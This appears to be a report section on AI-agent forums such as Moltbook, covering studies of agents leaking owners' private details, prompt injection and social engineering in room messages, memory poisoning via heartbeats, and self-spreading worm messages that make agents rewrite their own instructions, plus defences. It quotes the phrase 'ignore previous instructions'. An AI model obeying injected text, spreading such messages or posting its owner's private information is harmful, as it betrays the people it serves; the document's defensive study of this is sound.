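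### Lasting record or private channel

The best reason to keep public messages is that somebody may need them as evidence. A person libelled by an agent has to show what it wrote, and a correction makes more sense next to the original claim. Independent copies can also expose tampering. When Wiz replaced the text of a live Moltbook post, a copy from the day before would have revealed the change. Gautam and colleagues' archive is less suited to this because it keeps only the latest version of each post it collected, so it may overwrite the original with the altered text.

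Long records also help researchers. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of comments per post in Moltbook's launch phase closely followed a power law, with a few posts attracting a very large share. Over eight months, a different curve fitted better, so a short record would have been misleading. Gautam and colleagues warn that access to Moltbook may change under Meta, and an archive would then be the only source for the early months.

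Owners and bystanders have good reasons to want messages to expire or be encrypted. An agent may post something its owner never saw, as happened in Shapira and colleagues' study, and the people it writes about may not use agents at all. Old messages can also keep influencing any agent that reads them. Expiry limits how many readers see a message later, and encryption prevents the host from reading it. But encryption also prevents the host from noticing abuse, and expiry can protect a libeller as much as a victim.

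For conversation among agents, a reasonable compromise is to delete the text after a short time and keep signed hashes for much longer. Anyone who had saved a harmful message could then prove that it had appeared in the room. However, nobody could later study the room as a whole, or investigate a message that no reader had saved. Forums meant mainly for public debate have a stronger case for keeping the text, as long as people can get personal data removed.

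### The posts that asked for privacy

In Moltbook's first days, some posts proposed an end-to-end encrypted platform where agents could talk without people reading their messages. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* reported this when the forum had about 37,600 registered agents. One agent claimed to have already built one, but the site appeared to be empty.

These posts are weak evidence that agents wanted privacy. Gizmodo described the bots as performing autonomy and noted that chatbots need little prompting to produce such talk. People could also have written the posts themselves.

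Broader data on posting times can't identify who wrote a handful of posts in January. Brach and colleagues cite an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that owners often prompted the posts. Gautam and colleagues found that over 78 days, each hour of the day had between 3.45% and 5.34% of the posts, which they attribute to automation. De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify how independently the agents act, but think there are too many posts for people to have controlled each one.

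Private channels for agents exist, and people have built them for ordinary reasons. The directory entry for Safebot Chat recommends it to anyone who doesn't want to leave readable text on somebody else's disk. That could include a company whose agents discuss its customers. The agents' supposed requests for secrecy were posted on a public forum, and all four research copies begin on 27 January, before the article appeared.

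## Private information in agents' public posts

An agent can leak private information without an attacker, by publishing a private detail simply because it fits what the agent is writing. In contrast, Ash handed over its owner's emails because somebody asked for them, and Wiz found Moltbook's keys because it went looking.

Suppose Nadia's agent also manages her calendar, and somebody in the "transit" room asks whether the 8:10 bus is reliable.

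1. The agent's software puts the question into the model's context, next to Nadia's instructions and the agent's notes.
2. The agent looks for past journeys and opens her calendar, which adds three late arrivals at a kidney clinic to the same context.
3. The model writes: "The 8:10 was late on the last three Tuesdays. My owner keeps missing the start of her dialysis."
4. The software posts both sentences.

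The first sentence of the message answers the question, but the second also reveals an illness. The calendar and the question are in the model's context as one text, and nothing in it marks which facts the agent may post. Nadia's credential doesn't prevent this disclosure, because it limits where and how often the agent posts, and the message is within those limits.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement on Moltbook. The OpenClaw agent that reads its owner's documents and drafts messages can also post on the forum, where it still has whatever information it picked up from that work. Recent models also share private information when they shouldn't. In an *AgentCIScope* (2026) example with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, somebody in human resources asks an agent to send an update about a job candidate. The agent finds a background-check record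 and needlessly passes it on to the hiring manager.

### What counts as a leak

Researchers usually define such leaks using *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a disclosure is acceptable therefore depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about and what the people involved could expect. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer.

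A sentence can contain both a fact that is acceptable to share and a private one. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that serve several people in one organisation, labels the two separately. A colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know that somebody is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. In Nadia's case, a post in the room could mention the late buses but not the clinic.

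A public room is the hardest case because anyone may read what an agent posts. People rarely expect strangers to read facts from a calendar, a mailbox or a private conversation. The owner also can't undo a leak, since programs like the one run by Gautam and colleagues copy new posts within minutes.

Still, a personal detail isn't always a leak. An owner who uses an agent to advertise a consulting business wants it to mention their profession. Researchers who study public posts rarely know what the owner wanted, so they rely on a language model or a human rater to guess.

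### What agents have revealed on Moltbook

Luo and colleagues studied 44,588 posts from Moltbook's first week, written by 10,659 agents whose owners had linked an X account. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku, check each post for details about the owner, and ignored anything already in the agent's public profile. They counted 6,220 posts (14.0%) as revealing such details. Just over a third of the agents had written at least one of these posts.

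| Kind of detail | Share of the revealing posts | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 75.5% | 27.3% |
| Location | 27.2% | 12.1% |
| Family and relationships | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Finances | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Daily routines | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Health | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Many of these details are mild, such as an owner developing Android apps, but others are serious. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts, and another listed its owner's illnesses. Readers could connect such remarks to a particular X account because these agents' profiles linked to one.

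The 14.0% includes only posts that Claude Haiku flagged with high confidence. Luo and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 12.0% of these flags were wrong, as were 41.1% of the medium-confidence flags they had left out. Claude Haiku also missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it did not flag. Applying these error rates to the whole set gives about 18%, so the published figure probably understates the share of posts that appear to reveal private information.

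The figure may overstate real leaks. A model can make up a human and details about their life, and the raters could not check whether a detail was true. Some owners may also have told their agents to share private information. Luo and colleagues doubt that such instructions explain most cases, because 47.4% of the revealing posts had a negative or mocking tone. But an owner may enjoy an agent's mockery, and a complaint about being poor can be part of an appeal for donations.

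In the same study, agents whose writing resembled their owners' posts on X were more likely to reveal private information. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity score was associated with a rise of 1.32 percentage points in the likelihood of disclosure. This fits the idea that both the style and the disclosures come from private material the agent has absorbed, but the effect is small and the study can't establish the cause.

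Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, searched for a different kind of leak in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They used regular expressions, patterns that match text of a certain form, such as four numbers separated by dots for an internet address. They then tested many of the matches, for example by sending a key to the service it appeared to belong to.

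| Pattern | Distinct matches | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,237 | Undeterminable |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 806 | 321 responded |
| Passwords | 55 | Undeterminable |
| API keys, login tokens and private keys | 38 | 14 invalid, 24 undeterminable |
| Credit card numbers | 159 | None valid |
| Ethereum addresses | 12,470 | 3,529 had past transactions |
| Solana addresses | 19,664 | 1,169 had past transactions |
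| Bitcoin addresses | 230 | 34 had past transactions |

Zerhoudi and colleagues call some of these matches credential leaks, but they didn't confirm that any of the keys worked. Some keys were several days old when the researchers tested them, so the owners may already have cancelled them. Other matches may have been examples or made up.

The confirmed matches may not be leaks either. A response from an IP address shows only that a computer is running there, and the same study found posts that narrated attacks on particular IP addresses. A software version such as 2.4.1.0 also looks like an IP address. People publish wallet addresses to receive money, so an agent could have copied one from anywhere. In several cases that Zerhoudi and colleagues sampled, the transactions were much older than the post.

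Even if every key and password in the table had been genuine, they would number only 93 in about eight million posts and comments. Remarks about an owner's life, such as a mention that the owner is broke, are far more common, and regular expressions can't find them.

### A simulated forum with known secrets

On Moltbook, researchers can't be sure which details in agents' posts are true. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating a similar forum with made-up owners, so the researchers had a complete list of what each agent could reveal.

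The personalities of the 2,533 agents came from introductions on the real forum. Each agent also received a fictional owner with about 97 private details in ten areas: general identity, finance, health, mental health, legal matters, relationships, housing, employment, education and scheduling. A third of the agents ran on GPT-5, a third on GPT-5-mini and a third on GPT-5-nano.

The simulation covered 25 days and 124 communities. Each time an agent became active, its model received its personality, the owner's full profile, its saved notes, and instructions for the forum. The agent could then browse, search, vote, post, reply and update its notes. No attacker took part, and nobody planted posts to encourage disclosure. Afterwards, GPT-5-nano compared every message with its author's private profile and marked which of the ten areas it revealed.

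About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies (2.2%) leaked private information. General identity information appeared in 1,496 of them, employment in 921, scheduling in 812 and mental health in 767. More than 16% of messages in the community for introductions contained leaks, compared with under 2% in those about memory and agent tools.

In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the forum. They tested seven models, the three from before plus GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 3 models, with ten new fictional owners. They left one version of the forum unchanged and planted popular posts in the other four. In these posts, invented agents casually revealed details about their humans. The number of planted posts ranged from one in the busiest community to one in every community. The posts made sharing look normal but contained no requests.

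Half of the runs included an instruction not to disclose private information. Its effect depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Leaking messages without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

In the worst example, an agent with the instruction revealed private information in 27 of its 29 messages. Across the OpenAI models, the leak rate was 45.3%, and Priyanshu and colleagues report that it stayed above 37.8% with the instruction. They compare the 45.3% with 19.95% in CIMemories, an older test in which a model completes a single task. Those tasks are quite different from chatting on a forum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other agents being present.

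The two experiments also produced very different figures, 2.2% and 45.3%. The second used different owners and some older models, included planted posts in four of its five versions, and started the agent in communities that matched its owner's interests in half of its runs. Neither figure is a good forecast for a real agent. Every simulated agent had its owner's whole profile in its context, which real agents usually don't have, but real agents can run for months and open new files.

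The counts also depend on GPT-5-nano's judgement, which Priyanshu and colleagues did not compare with human ratings. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the messages in the first experiment, more than 1,100 of the 2,500 leaks would be false positives. Priyanshu and colleagues call their figures an upper bound.

### Whether one disclosure draws out another

In the simulated forum, 12.8% of replies contained a leak when the previous reply did, compared with 1.6% when it did not. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leaking is contagious and makes the next leak eight times as likely. Their introduction gives 5.1 times, which doesn't match these percentages. In one thread, a neutral opening post drew replies containing a name, an age, an employer and health information, and later agents added family stories that nobody had asked for.

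A plausible explanation is that the model has the earlier replies in its context when it writes, and language models tend to continue the pattern of the text before them. If three agents have introduced their humans by name and job, a fourth is likely to do the same.

But the figures would look similar without any contagion, because some communities invite disclosure. Suppose that no agent influences another, and that 5.3% of replies are in a community where each has a 16% chance of leaking, while the rest are in places where the chance is 1%. The overall rate is then 1.8%, as in the simulation. Nearly half of the leaks are in the first community, so a reply that follows a leak has an 8.1% chance of leaking too, nearly five times the 1.7% chance after a clean reply.

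The observed ratio is higher, so contagion may well explain part of it. A proper test would give the same agent the same thread with and without an earlier disclosure. The frozen forums came close to this, but Priyanshu and colleagues don't give separate leak rates for the five versions.

### Other tests with several agents

An agent in a group chat has to decide what it may tell everyone. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested this in scenarios such as a group planning a birthday party, where one member's agent knew that its owner had lost a job. When given no advice on privacy, the eight models stated or hinted at between 16% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 30% (Kimi K2.5) of the private items. The chats had three to six participants, so they were much more private than a forum.

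Longer conversations give an agent more chances to leak. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, had pairs of agents talk for either one turn or six. The share of private details revealed by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose from 1.6% with one turn to 4.9% with six. (A table in the paper gives rates ten times as high, but the ratio is the same.) The abstract mentions this tripling, but it does not hold for all models. The rate rose by 40% for a small Llama model and hardly changed for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. Most models leaked the most in the first or second turn, so the total grew while the risk per turn fell.

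Sharma and colleagues also found a link between usefulness and leaks. None of their seven models shared most of the information a task required while revealing little else. All seven were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Gupta and colleagues, whose tests include the newer Kimi K3, report that even state-of-the-art models can't reliably filter out inappropriate details. The agents were more likely to pass on private information when it seemed relevant to the task, as the dialysis remark does.

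### How a small risk grows with repeated posting

An agent that rarely leaks can still be likely to leak eventually. If each post has a chance *p* of revealing something private, and the posts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* posts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each post has a 0.1% chance of revealing private information, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 posts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that posts at every thirty-minute heartbeat reaches 1,000 posts in three weeks. Moltbook's busiest account in Exame's sample, with 410 posts a day, would reach that number in less than two and a half days.

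The lower rows of the table apply the reductions from *Got a Secret?* to the same starting risk.

| Chance of a leak per post | 100 posts | 1,000 posts | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.08%, after a 20% reduction (GPT-4o) | 7.7% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.021%, after a 79% reduction (GPT-5) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |

Leaks in real posts are not independent of each other. An agent that has saved its owner's diagnosis in its notes may mention it repeatedly, while another never opens a private file. The risk also changes when the owner connects a mailbox, switches models or sends the agent to a community where many posts are introductions. If seeing a leak makes other agents more likely to leak, the risk also depends on what other agents have just written.

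These differences change how many agents leak. Suppose one agent in ten leaks in 1% of its posts and the other nine never leak. The average is still 0.1% per post, but after 1,000 posts each, only about 10% of the agents have leaked, rather than the 63% expected if they all leaked at the average rate. The owner of a leaky agent can expect about ten leaks over those posts.

The Moltbook data show some sign of this unevenness. If each post had independently had the average 14% chance of revealing private information, at least 53% of the agents with five or more posts should have revealed some. Luo and colleagues found that 47.9% had. Either the disclosures were concentrated in certain agents, or agents that posted a lot revealed less per post. An owner therefore can't judge their own risk from the average, and would do better to look at what their agent can access and what it has already posted.

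### Telling the agent to keep secrets

The simplest defence is to give the agent a privacy instruction, which usually helps somewhat. Besides the reductions in *Got a Secret?*, Sharma and colleagues report that such an instruction cut leaks by about 61% on average, with almost no loss of usefulness. Their instruction asked the agent to consider who would receive each detail and whether the person concerned could expect that. But their results for three individual models in six-turn conversations were much weaker. Leaks fell by 43% and 16% for two of the models and rose slightly for the Llama model.

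Privacy instructions can also make agents leak more. Wang and Jiang gave agents acceptable substitutes for private facts, such as "has some health considerations that limit activity" in place of a cancer diagnosis. In some settings this increased leaks, because the agents brought up a subject they would otherwise have left alone. A flat rule against mentioning the owner may therefore work better in a public room than a list of substitutes, though they did not test this on a public forum.

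Other instructions may make agents reveal more private information. When Sharma and colleagues stressed that the task had to succeed, leaks rose by 39%, even though they also told agents in the same instruction to leave out private information. Moltbook's instructions encourage agents to take part because "communities need participation to thrive", according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Nobody has measured whether this encouragement makes agents reveal more.

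### Checking posts before they leave

An output filter is a program that checks each message before it reaches the room. Regular expressions work well for secrets with a fixed format, such as many API keys. If the owner's software holds the actual keys, it can block any message that contains one, which avoids the false matches that Zerhoudi and colleagues encountered. An agent could still get past such a filter by splitting the key in two or encoding it.

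Catching personal remarks requires a filter that can interpret language. Luo and colleagues used Claude Haiku to study posts after publication, but its error rates suggest how it might perform as a filter. Blocking every post it flagged with high or medium confidence would have stopped about 93% of the disclosures. It would also have blocked roughly 2,100 other posts, or about one in 20. The estimate of missed disclosures is based on only six cases in a sample of 361, and nobody tested the filter on agents that could rewrite a blocked post and send it again.

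A filter also has to check everything an agent can make public. On Technocore, an agent can post by fetching a web address that contains the message, so a filter that checks only the official posting tool would miss those posts. Profile descriptions and file names are public too. An owner who reads every draft may notice private information that a filter can't, but then the agent can't post unattended.

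### Using a separate agent for public posts

The owner could instead run two agents, one with access to private files and another that posts in public and has never had access to them. The second can't reveal a diagnosis that isn't in its context, no matter how long it posts or what other participants write. This doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so in principle it is the strongest of these defences.

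No study in this area has tested exactly this set-up on a public forum. The closest evidence comes from systems that divide private data among several agents. Gupta and colleagues found that dividing the data reduced violations considerably, but mostly because the agents shared less information of any kind, and the results became less useful. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test with 1,000 scenarios from areas such as healthcare and finance, found leaks in 27.2% of final outputs from groups of agents and 43.2% from single agents. But the groups' total exposure was 68.9% when it also counted their shared memory and the messages between agents.

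In those systems, some agents still held private data and could pass it to the others. Private data could also reach the public agent if the private agent wrote summaries for it, or if both used the same notes. The separation works only if the public agent has its own memory and accounts and cannot open the owner's files. The owner also has to avoid telling it anything private, since whatever they type becomes part of its context.

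The drawback is that the public agent knows less. Nadia's agent could still answer from the published timetable, but it would not know that the 8:10 had been late. She could give it a file with only the dates and delays, which would contain the useful part of the leaked message without mentioning the clinic. For an agent that posts often, this is probably the best choice, with a simple filter for keys as a second layer.

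### Rooms that reject owners' details

A room can also reject personal information. *Agentspace*, Timi0217's instructions for a small service with group chats for agents, requires each new agent to submit a description of its abilities. The service rejects descriptions that contain an owner's name, email address, phone number or location, or phrases such as "my owner". The rule is easy to enforce because the description has fixed fields and an agent can explain what it does without those details.

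The instructions describe no such check for chat messages, where Nadia's agent would make its mistake. They also list requests for reading a room's full history without an API key, so anyone with the room's ID could see what an agent accidentally revealed. The description must also list the systems the agent can reach, such as "Gmail API" or an internal customer database. An attacker could use that list to work out which agents are worth manipulating, even though it doesn't name the owner.

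Extending the check to messages would be difficult. A host can ban the words "my owner", but an agent could write "a friend of mine" or leave the person out of the sentence. The host also doesn't know which facts are private. In *Got a Secret?*, GPT-5-nano needed the owner's whole profile to identify leaks, and giving every host such a profile would create a larger privacy problem than it solved. Even then, the host could only check a message after it had left the owner's machine.

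Timi0217 gives no figures on how many personal details the check catches. A room may be able to do no more than avoid inviting such details, since the simulated forum's community for introductions had at least eight times the leak rate of the communities about memory and agent tools. An owner can also keep an agent out of introduction communities.

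## Messages that steer the agents that read them

An agent that never reveals anything private can still cause trouble if a message in the room changes what it does. Anyone who can post in a room can reach other people's agents, which are there to respond to what they read.

An agent's software labels each piece of text in the model's context with a role, such as "user" for text from the agent's owner or "tool" for text that a tool returned. Developers train models to follow the owner's instructions and to use tool results only as information. Room messages arrive as tool results, so in theory the model should not follow orders in them.

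*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well models keep track of the marks that label text by source, such as a user or a tool. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it read identical passages under different marks, and trained simple classifiers to identify the mark from that activity. They then gave four models text written in the style of a user but marked as a tool result. The style outweighed the mark, and the classifiers rated the passages as user text with an average probability of 76% to 88%.

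In another experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an order to send a private file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the order the same and varied the text around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifier rated the order least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the order most like user text. An attacker controls the surrounding text and can keep adjusting it.

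The classifier tests covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. In a separate test, all but one of the models obeyed plain injected orders at most 2% of the time, but text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which helps less against new ones.

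### Names, topics and room lists

The same risk applies to everything else a host returns, because it all goes into the same context. On Technocore, a room's creator chooses its name, and anyone can change the topic shown beside it. FLOP Labs therefore tells agents to treat the list of rooms as untrusted text. A room name can have up to 48 characters, enough for a short instruction with hyphens instead of spaces, and the list shows up to 120 characters of the topic. An agent looking for a room to join could read an injected instruction before opening any.

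A list of rooms can also steer the agents that read it. Only the host can write to Technocore's public log of new rooms, because a forged entry could send agents to a room chosen by an attacker. This prevents forged entries, but an attacker can get a genuine one by creating a room, and the entry will contain whatever name the attacker picked.

### Commands and persuasion

An injected command works only if the agent mistakes it for an instruction from someone it should obey. *Social engineering* persuades the agent by giving reasons, claiming authority or creating urgency, and it can work even if the agent knows it is talking to a stranger. A non-owner used it to get the agent Ash to hand over its owner's emails.

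A model that could always identify a text's source could reject every injected command and still be misled by a persuasive argument. Attackers can also combine commands with persuasion, for example by adding a false deadline to a hidden command.

### Two counts of attacks on Moltbook

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook for both kinds of attack. They used Gautam and colleagues' archive, which then held nine days of posts and comments from 27,269 agents. A program searched the text for word patterns typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 instances, of which 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection. The paper gives no example of an API injection, so it is unclear what the largest category contains.

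The percentages measure attempts, not successes, so they don't show that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, as stated in the abstract. Social engineering may well have been more common, since it takes no technical skill and an essay urging agents to break free of their owners fits in with Moltbook's ordinary philosophical posts.

But much of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. The 3.7% is about 590 instances. A second scan in the same paper, for attempts to manipulate agents, found 5,105 matches, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That is close to the roughly 5,077 instances of social engineering. The paper's main example of prompt injection is also a poor fit, because it is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with code to exploit it.

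The archive may also have missed many injections. 10a Labs found a spam campaign from 31 January, within the nine days, that posted an injected instruction 1,884 times, more than half of them in a single minute. The archive's program collects only 50 posts at a time, so it could have caught only a small part of such a burst.

Zhang and colleagues measured engagement by a post's score and its number of comments. Attack posts averaged a score of 309.3 and 8.0 comments, compared with 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts. The abstract's claim of six times higher engagement is therefore true only of scores.

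Average scores are a poor measure on Moltbook because a few posts receive nearly all the votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts took 96.64% of upvotes. In *Agents in the Wild*, the four highest-scoring posts are all classed as social engineering and have a combined 2.77 million points. If the paper's average of 309.3 points per attack post included all four, there would have to be at least 8,900 attack posts, but its other averages imply only about 5,600. The sixfold difference therefore depends heavily on how many of these four posts the average includes.

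The scores may also be unreliable. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the data, which the flaw in the voting system could explain. Three of the top four posts came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, accounts that Li suspects share an operator.

Replies are the best evidence in the study of whether the attacks worked. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17.0% as philosophical discussion. But an agent can claim to have done something without doing it, or obey without replying. Copied templates also made up 51.2% of all comments in the data, so many replies may have come from simple scripts. The study shows that agents were exposed to attacks, but not that any agent suffered harm.

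10a Labs, in *When Agents Talk*, counted differently and arrived at a much higher share of harmful content.

| | *Agents in the Wild* | *When Agents Talk* |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 28 January to 5 February | 28 January to 13 February |
| Material | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | 228,684 posts |
| Method | Word patterns | A language model, with human checks |
| Share flagged | 3.3%, if no text counts twice | 18.28% |
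| Evidence of harm to agents | Wording of replies only | None |

Manipulative posts account for most of the 18.28%, at 12.88% of the total. This category includes flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and 10a Labs warn that it may be too broad. Malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal keys, made up only 1.48%, and a security expert reviewed these by hand. Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, so an owner can't avoid them by keeping an agent out of a few bad communities.

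10a Labs state that they documented exposure but did not measure whether any agent changed its behaviour. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) covers how common persuasive posts were but not how they spread over time.

### What an agent remembers from a heartbeat

Researchers can measure changes in behaviour more easily on a forum they control. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a private copy of Moltbook and added posts containing false claims. The posts contained no commands and looked like ordinary advice. Three posts recommended software versions with security flaws, three recommended the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited papers that don't exist.

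Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. All ran on the model Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, such as bold, cheerful or sceptical. A false claim could affect an agent's later work as follows:

1. The agent's heartbeat fires, and it reads the forum in the same session in which it talks to its owner. The owner usually sees none of this, because the agent reports only what seems to need attention.
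2. The claim stays in the model's context. If the owner now asks a related question, the claim can influence the answer.
3. The owner asks the agent to save what it has learned, and the agent writes the claim into its memory file, possibly without recording where it came from.
4. In a later session, the software loads the memory file, and the agent gives the claim as its own knowledge.

The agents were most easily misled when a moderator had posted the claim and every commenter agreed. When the owner then asked a question in the same session, the bold agent gave the bad answer in 61% of runs and the sceptical one in 17%, with an average of 47% across all five agents. Agreement among commenters mattered more than the moderator's authority. This helps attackers because one person can create several accounts that agree with each other.

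Zhang and colleagues then started a new session, so that only the memory file could carry the claim over. They also repeated the test with each false post among 19 harmless ones.

| What the owner asked the agent to save | Claim saved | Misled later | Claim saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting (a casual hint) | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
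| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| All useful findings, after reviewing the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The last column is the most realistic, and its rates are well below the 76% in the abstract. Each figure covers 45 runs (nine claims with five agents), so 17.8% means eight runs. The agents were misled less often when they could search the web. The highest rate fell from 75.6% to 42.2% in the first test and from 17.8% to 11.1% in the second.

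The zeros in the first row show that these agents didn't save the claims unless someone asked. But OpenClaw can also be set to save notes automatically before it shortens a long session, and an owner who uses this setting might get a different result.

All five agents used the same small model, which also judged whether each answer was misleading, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. The agents ran on the OpenClaw version of 24 January. A later update removes uneventful heartbeats from the session's record, but an agent may still read the forum in the same session as the owner's conversation.

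### How one message reaches many agents

A message keeps reaching new readers until the host drops it, because each agent fetches its own copy. On Technocore, repeating a message every 50 posts can keep it among the messages every newcomer gets first. Votes have a similar effect on Moltbook because they move a post up the rankings.

Even a message that only one reader in a hundred obeys can steer about five agents in a room of 500. The host may also have little time to react. *Agents in the Wild* reports that, among Moltbook posts that got any comments, half got the first one within 16 seconds.

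A message spreads further if the agents that accept it also repeat it. Suppose each agent that repeats it reaches *r* agents that haven't seen it, and a share *p* of those accept and repeat it. The number of agents newly repeating the message is then multiplied by *rp* each round, so it grows while *rp* is greater than 1. In a single room, this growth soon stops because everyone has already read the original. The message keeps spreading only if agents carry it into other rooms. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 72.5% of agents posted in only one community, which would slow the spread.

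*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message could spread between OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. A trial succeeded if an agent changed its own standing instructions, acted on the change after a restart and then passed the message on. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model.

Some chains continued for five steps, the most the test allowed. Chains were shorter when each agent had to write out the message, because the wording became weaker and vaguer as it was passed along. Links and installable skills didn't weaken this way, since every agent received the same file.

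Making up to three attempts instead of one raised the attacker's success rate against every model, by 8 to 24 percentage points. Against the most resistant model, the rate rose from 22% to 40%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 53%, so an agent that resisted once was more likely to resist again.

These trials show that such a chain is possible with real agent software, but not that one has occurred on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues also project how an attack might spread through 40,000 agents, but they assume each agent is in contact with five others in every round.

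### Following a host's instruction file

In the attacks so far, someone has to trick or persuade the agent. An attacker doesn't need to do this if the agent already fetches and follows a file from the host, as in Moltbook's January set-up. An intruder who changed that file could give new instructions to most of the agents within about four hours, the interval between their visits.

Whoever controls the file could also send a different version to one agent and restore the original afterwards. Other owners who checked the file would see nothing wrong.

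Strangers can exploit agents' habit of installing skill files. 10a Labs found Moltbook posts that offered agents new skills from unknown websites, with commands that saved them in the folder where agents keep their skills. The owner may have approved only Moltbook's own file, but installing a stranger's skill looks routine to the agent.

The owner is safer reading the file once and having the agent use a saved copy. The agent's software can then compare hashes to detect when the host has changed the original. FLOP Labs publishes a hash of Technocore's skill file, but on the same server as the file, so an intruder could replace both. The comparison is therefore useful only with a hash that the owner saved earlier. However, legitimate updates also have to wait until the owner has read them.

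### Treating messages as data

The simplest defence is a standing instruction to treat room messages as information and never as commands. None of these studies reports how well that instruction works in a public room. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it will sometimes fail, because the model must first recognise that the text is a room message. They also found that models treat the later parts of a long system prompt less like system instructions, so the instruction probably belongs near the beginning.

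The rule also doesn't protect against false information. The agents in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* treated the posts as information, which is how the claims misled them. A sceptical personality helped more, but the agent with one still gave some bad answers.

### Separating reading from acting

An owner can divide the work so the model that reads messages has no tools. It might return only a bus number and a delay, which a second program would act on without seeing the message. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, extends this idea by having one model plan all the steps from the owner's request before reading any outside text, while another extracts information from that text but can't use tools.

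An order in a message can't add a step to such a plan, but a false report of a delay can still end up in the result. The design suits a fixed task better than an open conversation, where the next step depends on what someone else has just written. In January 2026, Willison called CaMeL the most promising approach he had seen, but he had not yet found a convincing implementation.

A smaller change would be to run heartbeats in a separate session and label each saved note with its source. The agent could then see, for example, that the advice it saved on a software version came from a forum. Zhang and colleagues proposed both measures in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* but did not test them.

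### Limiting tools

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted text and send information out. An agent that takes part in a public room needs the last two, so its owner can remove only the access to private data. This is another reason to use a separate agent for public posts.

The harm an injected message can do also depends on the agent's power over its owner's machine. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw trusts responses from outside services and has privileged access to the computer, so a single injected message can lead to a wider compromise. In the *AgentWorm* tests, OpenClaw's own sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine, stopped the attack completely. This is the strongest result for any of these defences, though it comes from one laboratory and one kind of attack. Zhang and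 colleagues also examined public OpenClaw configurations and found none with the key protections switched on.

Blocking only harmful commands is less effective. With Kimi K2.5, the agent changed its instructions in 65% of trials, passed the message on in 55%, and ran the harmful command in 48%. Some agents therefore spread the attack without showing any damage themselves. Owners should also prevent agents that read public messages from editing their own standing instructions.

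### Known senders and signatures

An agent can ignore everyone except senders its owner has approved. This removes most of the text that strangers could use against it, along with fake agreement from newly created accounts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* did not test this restriction, but its results on agreement suggest that it would help. However, the agent loses much of the benefit of being in a public room.

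Approved senders can still pass on an attack. In the *AgentWorm* chains, each new victim received the message from another agent that had already been manipulated. An owner can use a list of known senders to decide whose messages the agent reads, but the agent still shouldn't take orders from those senders.

Signatures make such a list reliable, and they help assign blame because a victim can show which key signed a harmful message. But a signature doesn't change what the text does once it is in a model's context. A "verified" label might make a false claim more convincing, as a moderator's name did in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, though nobody has tested this for signatures.

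## Limits a room places on its participants

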